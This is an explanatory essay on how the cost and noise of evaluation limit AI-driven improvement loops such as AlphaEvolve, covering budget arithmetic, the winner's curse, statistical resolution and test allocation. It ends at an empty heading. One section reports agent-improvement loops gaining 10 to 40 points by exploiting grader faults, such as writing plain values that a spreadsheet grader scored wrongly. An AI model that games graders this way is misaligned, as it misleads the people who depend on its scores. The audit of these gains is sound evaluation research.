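# When testing costs more than inventing: how evaluation cost shapes search in AI-driven improvement loops

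## Loops that propose, test and keep changes, and when testing is the scarce input

An AI-driven improvement loop improves something through repeated trials. A language model proposes a change to a program, a prompt, an AI agent or a recipe for training a model, and a test measures the result. If the result is good enough, the loop keeps the change and later proposals build on it. Evolutionary algorithms have worked this way for decades, using random edits instead of a language model's proposals. Language models can propose sensible changes at little expense, but in many fields testing a change still requires a physical experiment, a trial on live users, an expert's judgement or a training run.

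A *candidate* is a proposed change or design that the loop could adopt. The *generator*, today usually a language model, is the part of the loop that proposes candidates. The *real evaluation* is the trusted, resource-intensive measurement of a candidate's quality, and the *evaluation budget* is the total money, time, labels, users or compute available for it. The *incumbent* is the version in use, which a candidate must beat.

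### One turn of the loop

AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, is the usual example (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The user supplies a first version of a program, with the parts open to change marked, and a function that runs any version and returns one or more scores. The system then repeats five steps.

1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, and a few others as inspiration.
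2. It builds a prompt from those programs, their scores and any background material from the user.
3. A language model replies with an edit, written as a passage to find and a passage to put in its place. The edited program is the new candidate.
4. The user's function runs the candidate and scores it.
5. The candidate and its scores go into the database, where the better scorers tend to become parents in later rounds.

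*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example in which the task is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or closed loops of four links. Each candidate is a short program that builds a network. The program's score is the number of links in its network, minus a penalty for any triangle or four-link loop.

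On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. It also found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the method known since 1969 needs 49. These results all depend on step 4, the only step the system does not supply. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the commercial version includes the language models, the program database and the component that writes prompts, but customers have to build the evaluator themselves because the right measure depends on their business. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that tasks requiring experiments by hand are also outside the system's scope.

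### What one test costs

The obvious cost of testing is the money spent on computing, materials, laboratory time and wages. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate.

Waiting time is separate from expense, because more machines can shorten the wait without reducing the bill. It matters in a loop because each round builds on the last. Novikov and colleagues point out that when slow evaluations run one after another, new generations appear less often and the system gets fewer chances to build one improvement on another. Adding equipment does not shorten every wait. A laboratory that tests fifty batteries at once gets more results per week, but it waits just as long for the first one.

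A live trial adds risk to users, because they use the candidate before anyone knows whether it is worse than the current version. The worse it is, the more it harms them. The supply of users is also limited. Schmit, Shah and Johari (2018) note in *Optimal Testing in the Experiment-rich Regime* that large web companies may look for relative changes of 0.5% or less in the share of visitors who buy or sign up, and that one such experiment may need millions of users.

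A candidate's measured score can vary between runs even when its true quality stays the same, so a single run is weak evidence of quality. Repeating runs to reduce this noise multiplies the resources each evaluation takes. *AdaEva* (Nguyen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines loops that design optimisation algorithms, where one evaluation can mean running the candidate on tens or hundreds of problem instances. One of its set-ups has 24 test functions with 3 instances each, so a full evaluation takes 72 runs. Fully testing 10 new candidates in each of 20 generations takes 14,400 runs, which is the entire budget. In wireless engineering, *Autonomous Discovery of Wireless Communications Algorithms* (Aït Aoudia, Hoydis and colleagues, 2026) scores candidates by random simulation. More accurate simulations take longer, so a fixed budget allows fewer generations.

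Evaluation cost varies widely across fields. *Janus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a paper on loops with expensive tests, compares two of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems with three engineering ones.

| Problem | What the validation consists of | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication scheme | Rebuild the target exactly and count the multiplications | about 0.7 milliseconds |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions (how many equal spheres can touch one) | Check the distances between 593 points | about 0.62 seconds |
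| Photonic cavity (a device that traps light) | One full three-dimensional simulation on 16 processor cores | about 10 hours |
| Network congestion control | Simulate 5 seconds of traffic among 6,144 computers | 11 to 27 hours |
| Fast-charging battery | Charge and discharge a physical cell 100 times, or until it fails | about 4 days |

The last row takes roughly 500 million times as long as the first. This ratio overstates the gap between the two kinds of search because the mathematical rows include only the time to check a finished answer. During the search, AlphaEvolve ran each candidate matrix algorithm from several random starting points, and on many other problems it gave each candidate program a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to look for a good construction. Evaluating a candidate could therefore take about a quarter of an hour, even when checking its answer took less than a second.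 The four-day battery test is still about 350 times longer than that, and it cannot be run on a rented server.

### Which input is scarce

The *binding constraint* on a process is the input that would raise output most if it were cheaper or more plentiful. Suppose a loop has 1,000 dollars to spend, and each candidate costs 0.10 dollars to generate and 10 dollars to evaluate. The loop can test 99 candidates. If generation were free, it could test 100. If evaluation cost half as much, it could test 196. Evaluation is therefore the binding constraint, and a generator that is cheaper but no better would hardly change the outcome.

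A budget *B* pays for *N* = *B* / (*g* + *e*) tests, where *g* is the cost of generating a candidate and *e* is the cost of evaluating it. A small percentage cut in either cost raises *N* in proportion to that cost's share of the total. Here, generation accounts for about 1% of the total and evaluation about 99%. Measuring how the budget is split therefore shows which input is scarce.

The example counts tests, but users want improvement. Suppose the loop spends $1 instead of 10 cents generating each tested candidate, either by using a stronger model or by producing ten drafts and testing only the most promising. It can then afford 90 tests instead of 99, so the change is worthwhile if the average test yields over 10% more improvement. When evaluation is the binding constraint, the best use of cheap generation is therefore to make each tested candidate better.

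FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used small language models, drew millions of samples and needed each evaluation to take at most 20 minutes on one processor. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and needs only thousands of samples, so Novikov and colleagues can consider using 100 compute-hours to evaluate each candidate. The two systems also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stronger models.

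Money may also be the wrong unit for measuring how scarce testing is. A laboratory with one battery rig and a test that takes four days gets about 91 results a year, however little it pays for ideas.

### The argument and who has made it

Set out as premises, the case for designing a search around its evaluations runs as follows.

1. Generating a candidate costs far less than giving it a real evaluation.
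2. Real evaluation gets cheaper slowly, or not at all, as generators improve.
3. The loop cannot do without real evaluation, because neither the generator nor any cheaper check picks out the good candidates reliably enough.
4. Some evaluations do much more than others to find an improvement, and a searcher can partly tell in advance which they will be.

If all four premises hold, progress depends mainly on how many real evaluations the loop can run and how well it chooses them, so a designer should aim for the most improvement per evaluation. The fourth premise is easy to overlook, but without it, choosing carefully would gain nothing, even though evaluation would still be scarce.

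The idea is older than current language models. Schmit and colleagues were thinking of web companies that run A/B tests, which show different versions of a page to different visitors. They used the term "experiment-rich" for a setting where possible experiments are abundant and observations are costly. Most earlier work on experimental design considered one experiment at a time, but they included an opportunity cost, because a visitor assigned to one experiment can't be used in another that might have done better.

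Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that AI has made real evaluation, rather than generation, the main bottleneck wherever a test takes hours or days. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that in science generally, if hypotheses cost almost nothing and laboratory work costs as much as before, automation moves the backlog to the laboratory. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply the point to the whole economy in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. In their model, the cost of automating a task falls exponentially, but human time limits how far the cost of verifying the result can fall, so the scarce input is people's capacity to check machines' work.

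*Scaling Science* (Ding, 2026), a proposal for a network of automated laboratories with a shared record of experiments, gives the fullest recent account of testing as the scarce input. Ding argues that as language models get better at generating and selecting candidates, the bottleneck in discovery shifts to evaluation and physical feedback. Ding concludes that the method of evaluation should be chosen together with the candidate. A weak idea might wait or get only a quick computational check, while a promising one in a field with no reliable simulation might go straight to the laboratory.

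Agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it seems, because Ding's paper is a proposal, Catalini and colleagues build a theoretical model, and neither measures how much faster discovery would go if tests required fewer resources. People who run such loops have better evidence for the first premise. Aït Aoudia and colleagues, who used one to design two kinds of wireless receiver algorithm, found evaluation typically took the largest share of both computing and time. Nguyen and colleagues cite a similar finding for another system, which spent most of its optimisation time evaluating the strategies it had generated. The formula above requires shares like these, though they come from a handful of systems.

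The second premise looks the most likely to fail. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* itself qualifies it, saying that validation stays expensive unless there is major investment in scientific infrastructure. Some measurements have already become cheap in bulk. Ding cites a study that obtained about 776,000 good-quality measurements of how stably proteins fold, under consistent conditions. Evaluations would not be scarce for a loop that needed only folding stability, though they still would be for one that needed to know whether a protein works as a drug.

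### Which tasks have cheap checks

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, AI researcher Jason Wei roughly sorts tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to do. Some, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check. Others, such as adding two 900-digit numbers, take about as long either way. Still others are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is good for people in general would take years.

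Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is verifiable when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks true quality, and scores come in degrees, so solutions can be ranked. The law is about training, but these five properties also apply to search, and Wei's main example, AlphaEvolve, is a search system. One of its problems, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five.

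The properties also correspond fairly well to the costs described above. Slow checks make the loop wait, and checks that track quality loosely have to be repeated. A pass-or-fail result gives the loop less information than a graded score would for the same effort.

As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved most of them. But Wei also remarks that a hard-to-verify benchmark would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference a good deal, since there are few such benchmarks to compare with. People who build a loop can partly choose how much work checking takes. An answer key or a thorough set of software tests takes work to prepare, but each check afterward takes almost none, so a long search can spread the initial work over thousands of candidates. This isn't possible for the diet, because nobody can write an answer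 key for it.

### When model calls are the scarce input

When evaluation is nearly free, the number of candidates a loop can test depends mainly on the cost of generating them. With the same budget of 1,000 dollars and generation cost of 0.10 dollars per candidate, but an evaluation cost of a tenth of a cent, the loop can test 9,900 candidates. Free evaluation would raise that only to 10,000, while halving the generation cost would raise it to 19,607.

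In much of the mathematics done with AlphaEvolve, testing an idea takes fewer resources than proposing one. Georgiev and colleagues note that a call to a language model usually uses vastly more resources than checking a network of points, so they have the model write search programs. Each program runs for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, and may test millions of constructions.

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *FrugalEvo* that model calls often account for the largest part of the cost of a search in computational optimisation, so they judge methods by the improvement gained per dollar of model use. In their system, a strong, expensive model suggests strategies, and a cheaper one writes and refines the code. On a standard puzzle, packing circles into a square, the system reached a top score for $1.68 with one pair of models and nearly matched it for $0.55 with another. Two systems that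 use teams of agents had spent about $50 on average for comparable results. Chen and colleagues note that the method does not readily extend to fields such as biology, where evaluating a solution may involve laboratory work.

The best choice of model depends on which input is scarce. On one easy-to-check problem, Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model with one that cost roughly 15 times less per unit of input and 30 times less per unit of output. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still beat the published record for less money, at a total of a few dollars. If each call were followed by a 10-dollar test, the cheap model's total bill would be nearly twice the strong model's.

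*Relay, Don't Route* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also divides a fixed budget for model calls between a cheap model and a strong one. In 60 trial runs of 100 generations each, more than three quarters of the total improvement came in the first 20 generations. During those generations, the cheap model achieved 82% to 101% of the strong model's gains, depending on the task. The paper's system, RelayEvolve, therefore explores with the cheap model, then hands a selection of its best and most varied programs to the strong one. RelayEvolve had the highest average score in 11 of 12 comparisons.

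The set-up accounts for evaluation only by limiting each run to 200 generations, which stands in for the computing cost of testing. In one case, a run that used the cheap model throughout reached this limit after spending less than half of the full budget for model calls. Its results were identical at all three budget levels because it could not use the extra money once it had no evaluations left.

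## What a noisy evaluation can and cannot tell apart

An AI agent that solves 40 of 64 test tasks may solve 43 when the same test is repeated, and perhaps 37 of a different 64, even though the agent hasn't changed. *Evaluation noise* is this variation around the agent's true quality, which is the average score it would reach over unlimited testing. A loop that keeps the top scorer therefore selects partly for quality and partly for luck. Luck matters more when the noise is large compared with the true differences between candidates.

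### The best of K candidates

Suppose a loop tests *K* candidates once each and keeps the best scorer. Let *s* be the standard deviation of the candidates' true qualities, and let *e* be the standard deviation of the noise in one score. (In the earlier budget formula, *e* was a cost.) Assume that quality and noise are independent and normally distributed. Let κ_K be the average value of the largest of *K* draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. It is about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.51 for 100.

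1. A measured score is true quality plus noise. The variances of independent quantities add, so measured scores have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²).
2. The best of *K* measured scores therefore lies, on average, κ_K·√(s² + e²) above the pool's mean.
3. True quality accounts for a fraction s²/(s² + e²) of the variance in measured scores. With normal distributions, the same fraction of a candidate's measured advantage is real on average, and the rest is luck.
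4. Multiplying the two gives the top scorer's true advantage over the pool's mean, κ_K·s²/√(s² + e²).

The best-scoring candidate's score tends to overstate its quality, because selection favours candidates with errors in their favour. The resulting gap between the measured and the true advantage is called the *winner's curse*. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) proves a version of this result that also allows for errors the candidates share.

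Suppose candidates' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and every candidate answers the same 64 test items, with a noise variance of 0.1 per item. The variance is 0.1 when any two candidates get different results on about a fifth of the items. Averaging over 64 items divides the variance by 64, so *e* = √(0.1/64) ≈ 0.040, or 4.0 points. The noise is twice the true spread, so only about a fifth of a measured advantage is real.

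| | Looks better than the pool's mean by | Is better by | Would be better by, without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 4 | 4.6 points | 0.9 points | 2.1 points |
| Best of 16 | 7.8 points | 1.6 points | 3.5 points |

Quadrupling the number of candidates adds 3.3 points to the winner's apparent lead but 0.7 to its real lead. The same money could have bought more test items for each candidate instead, and the next section covers that trade-off.

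These advantages are over the average candidate, but a loop needs candidates that beat the incumbent. If the average candidate is 3 points worse than the incumbent, the best of 4 looks 1.6 points better than the incumbent but is actually 2.1 points worse. Such deficits are realistic. Hu and Tang had small language models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks, and also scored every rewrite on 600 extra items. The first rewrite of a one-sentence instruction often helped. After that, only 4% to 39% of rewrites beat the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite was between 0.2 and 13.5 points worse.

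Hu and Tang also checked the formula. They picked each round's best rewrite using a small set of items, then measured that rewrite on other items. With 16 items, the winner's true advantage over its pool was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. Across nine settings and tests of 8 to 256 items, the formula's average error in predicting that fraction was 0.064. It overestimated the fraction where a few rewrites were disastrous, because these widen the spread of true quality without making the best candidates better. Using the actual distribution of effects instead of a bell curve cut the error to 0.034. Both predictions took their inputs from the same runs, so the check shows that the algebra fits. A loop that had to estimate *s* and *e* itself would predict the fraction less accurately.

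### The same result in decision analysis and plant breeding

Managers who rank projects by estimated value face the same problem. Smith and Winkler showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) that the option with the highest estimate should on average turn out worse than estimated, simply because it was chosen for its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good options and noise of standard deviation 1, the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value by 0.85 on average. This is κ_3, the value the formula gives when *s* is zero.

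The disappointment shrinks as the true differences between the options grow, though slowly. Smith and Winkler (2007) put it at 0.54 when neighbouring options are one noise standard deviation apart. That figure comes from a correction to their paper and is more than twice the one they first published. At that separation, an analyst picks the best of the three options 73% of the time. At three standard deviations, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the analyst picks the best option 98% of the time.

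Their remedy is to adjust each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing it with anything else. In the example above, a candidate's measured lead is multiplied by s²/(s² + e²), which reduces 4.6 points to 0.9. If every candidate's score is equally noisy, this shrinkage changes the expected improvement but not the ranking. When some candidates had shorter or noisier tests, their leads shrink more, so the top scorer may no longer be the best choice.

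Breeders have used the same algebra for longer. A wheat plant may yield well because of its genes or because of its patch of soil, but its offspring inherit only the genes. *Reinventing quantitative genetics for plant breeding* credits the geneticist Jay Lush with the breeder's equation, *R* = *h*²*S*, where *S* is how far the selected parents exceed their population's average, *R* is how far their offspring exceed that same average, and *h*² is heritability, the share of the variation that parents pass on. If we replace genes with true quality and soil with evaluation noise, the equation becomes step 4 of the derivation, with *S* = κ_K·√(s² + e²) and *h*² = s²/(s² + e²).

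*Resource Allocation for Maximizing Prediction Accuracy and Genetic Gain of Genomic Selection* gives an equivalent form, in which the gain equals the intensity of selection times the accuracy of the estimates times the true spread. Accuracy is the correlation between estimated and true values, s/√(s² + e²). In the example it is 0.45, so noise reduces the gain to less than half of what perfect selection from the same pool would achieve.

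*Strengthening Public Breeding Pipelines by Emphasizing Quantitative Genetics Principles* (Covarrubias-Pazaran, Martini and colleagues, 2021) uses the equation to advise public crop-breeding programmes. It divides the gain by the length of a breeding cycle, so a programme can progress faster by improving or repeating its field trials, choosing from more candidates, or shortening the cycle. An improvement loop has the same three options.

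### How small a difference a test can detect

The selection formula gives an average over many choices, but judging whether one particular change helped requires a different quantity. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) defines the *resolution* of an evaluation as the smallest true improvement it can reliably distinguish from noise. "Reliably" follows a common statistical convention, with a 5% chance of declaring a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

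Under that convention, detecting a true gap Δ between two candidates takes about

*N* = 2·(2.8/Δ)²·σ²

evaluations of each, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in one evaluation. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84, the cut-offs on the bell curve for 5% and 80%. Halving the gap quadruples the number of evaluations.

In the example, one 64-item test of each of two candidates has a resolution of about 16 points. Detecting a 2-point gap would require testing each candidate on nearly 4,000 different items, about 61 times as many. Yet the loop can still gain from differences far below 16 points. Two candidates typically differ by only 2 or 3 points, but the one that scores higher is truly better about 65% of the time. Selection weakens gradually as the noise grows, so a loop can improve on average even when nobody can tell which of its changes were improvements.

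Comparing two improvement methods takes more testing than comparing two finished candidates. Each run of a method ends with a different result, so σ² in the formula becomes σ² + τ², where τ is the standard deviation of true quality from run to run. Testing one result thoroughly reduces σ but does not change τ.

### Testing candidates on the same items

Some noise comes from the choice of test items. An easy set raises every candidate's score. If all candidates face the same set, that luck cancels when their scores are subtracted, an approach called *paired comparison*. For candidates A and B, the variance of the difference is

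Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2·Cov(A, B).

The last term, the covariance, is large when the same items are hard for both candidates. Testing every candidate on the same items requires no extra evaluation. If each candidate in the example instead had its own random set of 64 items and solved about half of them, the noise variance per item would be 0.25 instead of 0.1, and the real advantage of the best of 4 would fall from 0.9 points to 0.6.

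Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. For two models that each solve about half the problems, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of 11 points to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. Either pairing or averaging many answers to each problem reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4. The combination works so well because pairing removes much of the variation due to which questions are in the test, while averaging removes the randomness in a model's answers.

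Across many tests and more than 100,000 pairs of models, Wang found that randomness in the answers typically caused most of the noise that remained after pairing. Repeated runs help in that case, but unlike pairing, they require more evaluations. All of this evidence comes from tests that score answers for correctness, so it may not apply to other measures, such as quality ratings.

Comparing many candidates also makes false alarms more likely. Sixteen candidates make 120 pairs, so with a 5% false-alarm rate per comparison, about six pairs would appear to differ even if all sixteen candidates were equally good. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends paired analysis to any number of models and applies it to six models on 1,497 shared questions. Claims that one model outranked another held up only when the analysis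 accounted for both the pairing and the number of comparisons.

### Noise in loops that improve AI agents

Zeng and colleagues made the largest set of measurements of these quantities in working loops. Their Resolution Hypothesis is that such loops stall because they can't identify which candidates are improvements, rather than because the generator fails to propose any. The loops they studied keep the language model's weights frozen and rewrite its prompt, its stored memories, documents of advice called skills, or the harness, which is the code that runs the agent. They completed 1,030 runs across seven methods, six models and four benchmarks, and tested every result 8 or 16 times on held-out tasks, which aren't used to choose candidates.

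The repeated tests separate evaluation noise from real differences between runs of the same method. The noise had a standard deviation of 1.0 to 4.5 points, while the true quality of a method's results varied from run to run by 0 to 12.3 points. In 217 of 341 comparisons between methods, or between a method and the unimproved agent, the gap in long-run averages was smaller than one standard deviation of the difference between two single runs.

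Published margins are about that size. In nine papers on such methods, Zeng and colleagues found 171 results that compared a new method with a rival. The new method's median lead over its strongest rival was 3.4 points, and the middle half of the leads ranged from 1.2 to 6.6 points. None of the results included an error estimate, and only six averaged several runs. The table shows how many complete runs of each method are needed to detect such leads, and how often comparing single runs picks the best of four text-rewriting methods (random guessing would pick it 25% of the time).

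| Benchmark | Runs for a 1.2-point lead | For 3.4 points | For 6.6 points | Single runs pick the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench (editing spreadsheets) | 33 | 5 | 2 | 67% |
| OfficeQA (questions about Treasury documents) | 75 | 10 | 3 | 51% |
| ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) | 152 | 19 | 6 | 73% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 181 | 23 | 6 | 33% |

Evaluating each finished agent many times would cut the number of runs on Terminal-Bench from 23 to about 3, because most of the variation there is evaluation noise. On OfficeQA it would only cut the number from 10 to 5.

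Other researchers have found results just as unstable. *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) re-examines two methods that store written lessons as an agent works through a stream of tasks. Shuffling the tasks turned an expected improvement of 1.5% into a decline of 4.5%.

### Whether the pools contain good candidates

Better testing helps only if the generator sometimes proposes something useful. To check whether it does, Zeng and colleagues had a language model write 100 skills from its experience of ten Terminal-Bench tasks, then tried each skill 16 times on each of ten other tasks. The average success rate was 49.2%. Choosing the best skill for each task gave an estimated 61.8%, but much of that increase is the winner's curse, since a simulated pool of 100 identical skills reached 58.4% by the same calculation.

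The remaining 3.4 points are the evidence that some skills are really better. This figure ranged from 2.2 to 6.4 points, depending on how similar the skills could be in the statistical model. At the low end, the uncertainty range for the real skills overlapped with the range for identical skills.

Zeng and colleagues also point to one skill that reached 57.5% across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average, but luck alone might account for the whole lead. With 160 attempts per skill, the noise can have a standard deviation of almost 4 points, so the best of 100 identical skills could look nearly 10 points better than average.

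Another pool of 100 skills supports the claim better. On its 11 test tasks, only about 30% of the skills (±14 points) made the agent worse than it was at the start. Harmful rewrites were much more common in Hu and Tang's later rounds, when the incumbent instruction was already good. Both results make sense if only early improvements are easy to propose.

### Whether the loops can find them

Zeng and colleagues used the second pool to test ways of selecting skills. For each task, they gave a selector the result of one attempt with each skill and used the other attempts to determine which skills were actually better. Preferring the skill that had succeeded picked the better of two 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. The selection rules of two published methods, SkillOpt-Lite and GEPA, used two attempts and scored 48.6%. Language models that read the full record of the attempt scored between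 45% and 49%. None of these selectors did better with more candidates to choose from.

These numbers are less damning than they sound, because one pass-or-fail result provides very little information. On a task that an agent solves half the time, the noise in a single attempt has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. If the skills' true success rates had a standard deviation of 5 points, the selection model above would predict about 53% accuracy, so near-chance selection is roughly what we should expect. A loop that averages over many tasks could do better. The failure of the language-model judges is more informative, since they saw everything the agent did. However, a single model did all the judging, and a stronger one might notice more.

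Evidence from complete loops doesn't have this weakness. Zeng and colleagues re-evaluated eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite and eight of GEPA with each of two models. The loops had scored each new version of an agent's instructions once on 18 Terminal-Bench tasks, and Zeng and colleagues scored every version again, about eight times per task. The loops' own scores showed improvements of 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the repeated scores showed changes ranging from a gain of 0.4 points to a loss of 3.2. The paper's noise measurements imply that a single score on 18 tasks has a standard deviation of about 6 points, so chance alone could produce the whole apparent gain.

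They also tested the hypothesis by running SkillOpt-Lite with 16 validation attempts per candidate instead of one. Over 16 runs, the average final score on separate test tasks rose from 61.4% to 64.4%, and the best agent's score rose from 64.8% to 72.7%. The average is the better guide because the best agent was selected for its high score. With a single attempt, an ordinary candidate sometimes got a very high score by chance, became the incumbent and blocked every later candidate, a problem that acceptance rules have to address. The method for proposing candidates stayed the same, so the improvement came from better measurement, but it required 16 times as much evaluation per candidate.

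### Large gains that came from faulty graders

Some published gains, at 10 to 40 points, are much too large to be noise. Zeng and colleagues audited the largest gains on 12 benchmarks, using three models. For each benchmark, they identified the instruction most likely to be responsible for the gain and added only that instruction to the original agent. Across 27 combinations of model and benchmark with a reported gain above 3 points, the single instruction recovered a median of 90% of the gain.

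In most cases the rule exploited a grading fault. The SpreadsheetBench grader read formula cells without calculating them, so it counted any answer written as a formula as empty. An instruction to write plain values added about 30 points. LiveMathematicianBench asks for the strongest provable version of a theorem, and some questions included the option that another answer was correct but a stronger result could be proved. That option was the right answer in all 85 questions where it appeared. After Zeng and colleagues repaired the graders, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8.

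SpreadsheetBench also provides an unusually clean test of how small an improvement an evaluation can detect. Even with the repaired grader, writing plain values still raised the score by about 6 points, because the grading software couldn't calculate some formulas. When the gain was 30 points, all eight runs of SkillOpt-Lite with one model had discovered the rule to write plain values. When it was 6, only 2 of 12 newly produced sets of instructions made the agent follow the rule, although half of the sets stated it. On the 39 validation tasks, 6 points is two or three tasks, about the same as the difference between repeated runs.

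A large gain can also be genuine. On ALFWorld, two methods that rewrite the harness improved two of the models by 16 to 32 points, mainly because the original agent kept only its last two steps in memory. In one run, changing that one setting added 29 points. On HotpotQA, a test of multi-document questions, a gain of 5 to 8 points remained after the repair and came from finding more of the relevant articles. These loops can evidently find a change that helps on most tasks at once, but the evaluation can't distinguish a useful change of that size from an exploit.

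### Less noisy checks, and how far the findings reach

A pass-or-fail result leaves out most of what happened during an attempt. Zeng and colleagues suggest supplementing it with automatic checks on the agent's behaviour. One measures how often, when an agent checks its work, the output would reveal a failure. The noise in this measure had 13 to 57 times less variance than the noise in the final result (a standard deviation about 4 to 8 times smaller). Another showed that one method reduced how often agents tested their work after editing a file by 18 percentage points, a change that did not show up in their success rates.

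A low-noise measure is useful for selection only if it also varies with true quality, and nobody has shown that these measures do. An agent that checks its work more often doesn't necessarily solve more tasks. For that reason, Zeng and colleagues offer the measures as diagnostics and don't recommend using them to choose candidates.

The evidence about individual candidates comes only from Terminal-Bench, where evaluation noise was largest, and the re-evaluated loops covered only two methods and two models. The study did not include methods that retrain the model. Evaluations of stronger models may also be less noisy, although on Terminal-Bench the typical noise was about the same for all three models tested.

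*When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) reports less bleak results. Three skill-learning methods improved agents with every model tested, by 2.6 to 6.5 points averaged over six benchmarks and three complete runs. These are scores on final tests, so loops of this kind can accumulate modest real gains. But when the experimenters added noise to the learning process, in the form of several kinds of error, the agents kept only about a quarter to two fifths of the improvement.

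Zeng and colleagues also leave open whether resolution limits loops that evolve programs with deterministic scoring, such as AlphaEvolve on many of its mathematical problems. If the score is the number of links in a valid network, rechecking the program's output gives the same number, and that number is exactly what the user wants to increase. Then *e* is zero, and the best of 16 candidates is as good as its score indicates. Deterministic scoring doesn't always make *e* zero, though. An optimisation algorithm that gets the same score every time on 24 test functions may still have scored well because the designers happened to choose functions that suit it.

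## How many candidates to test, and how thoroughly

A loop with a fixed evaluation budget can test many candidates briefly or a few thoroughly. Testing more candidates makes it more likely that the pool contains an excellent one, but the shorter tests make it less likely that the loop will identify it. The best split depends first on whether adopting one candidate rules out adopting the others.

### When the loop can keep only one

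A loop that compares rewrites of the same prompt keeps at most one per round, because only one can be in use. In the last section's example, candidates' true accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise variance was 0.1 per test item. Suppose the loop can run 1,024 item-evaluations per round, where each is one candidate's attempt at one item. For each way of dividing these evenly among candidates, the selection formula gives the winner's average true advantage over the pool.

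| Candidates | Items each | Noise in each score | Winner's true advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 256 | 2.0 points | 1.46 points |
| 8 | 128 | 2.8 points | 1.66 points |
| 16 | 64 | 4.0 points | 1.59 points |
| 32 | 32 | 5.6 points | 1.39 points |
| 64 | 16 | 7.9 points | 1.15 points |

The optimum is nine candidates tested on about 114 items each, but any number of candidates from 6 to 14 comes within 3% of it, so misjudging the noise slightly does little harm. At the optimum, the noise in each score is about 1.5 times the true spread. Such tests are badly underpowered by statistical standards, but longer ones would leave too few candidates to choose from.

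Let *N* be the total number of item-evaluations, σ the standard deviation of the noise in one of them, and *R* = *N*·s²/σ². The advantage is then s·κ_K/√(1 + *K*/*R*), so the best *K* depends only on *R*, which is 4.1 here. Quadrupling the budget *N* or doubling the spread s raises *R* to 16.4 and the best *K* to about 17. A loop with four times the budget should therefore test about twice as many candidates, each about twice as thoroughly.

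*Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024), a study of A/B tests at Netflix, reports the same rise and fall in simulations of the one-winner case. It also gives an approximate formula that replaces κ_K with √(2 ln *K*) (the printed version lacks a factor of s²). The formula is easy to optimise by hand but inaccurate for small pools, and in this example it gives a best number of about 6.

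If the average candidate is again 3 points worse than the incumbent, the loop should adopt the winner only if its lead over the pool's average, after shrinkage, exceeds 3 points. With 16 candidates tested on 64 items each, the winner would need to score almost 15 points above that average, which hardly ever happens, so the average improvement per round is about 0.002 points. With 2 candidates on 512 items each, a lead of 4.5 points is enough, and the average improvement is about 0.04 points. Both improvements are tiny, and the figures assume normal distributions, but when most candidates are worse than the incumbent, it is clearly better to test fewer of them and test each on more items.

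### When the loop can keep every good candidate

Changes to separate parts of a product can often all go in together. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018), in *A/B Testing*, studied how a company should divide its users among tests of such changes. They call this the *A/B testing problem*:

1. The company has a number of candidates and *N* users. Each candidate's true effect comes from a distribution that describes how good such candidates usually are.
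2. The company decides how many users, *n*, to give each candidate's test. No user takes part in two tests.
3. Each test returns the true effect plus normally distributed noise with variance σ²/*n*.
4. The company adopts any set of candidates it likes, and its payoff is the sum of their true effects.

In the last step, the company should adopt a candidate if its expected true effect, given the test result, is positive. The split in step 2 then depends on a single curve, which Azevedo and colleagues call the *production function*. Its value *f*(*n*) is the average gain from testing one candidate on *n* users and then applying the adoption rule, compared with deciding without a test. If the average candidate is harmful, the company would reject it untested and gain nothing, so *f*(*n*) is the whole average gain.

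The shape of this curve for small tests matters most. If it rises steeply at first and then flattens, two half-size tests together yield more than a single full-size test. If it starts flat and then steepens, small tests are almost worthless, and the company should concentrate its users in a few large tests.

The model simplifies by treating effects as additive, although two changes can interfere with each other, and by running all the tests at once. In its basic form, a test uses no resources other than its users.

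### The normal case

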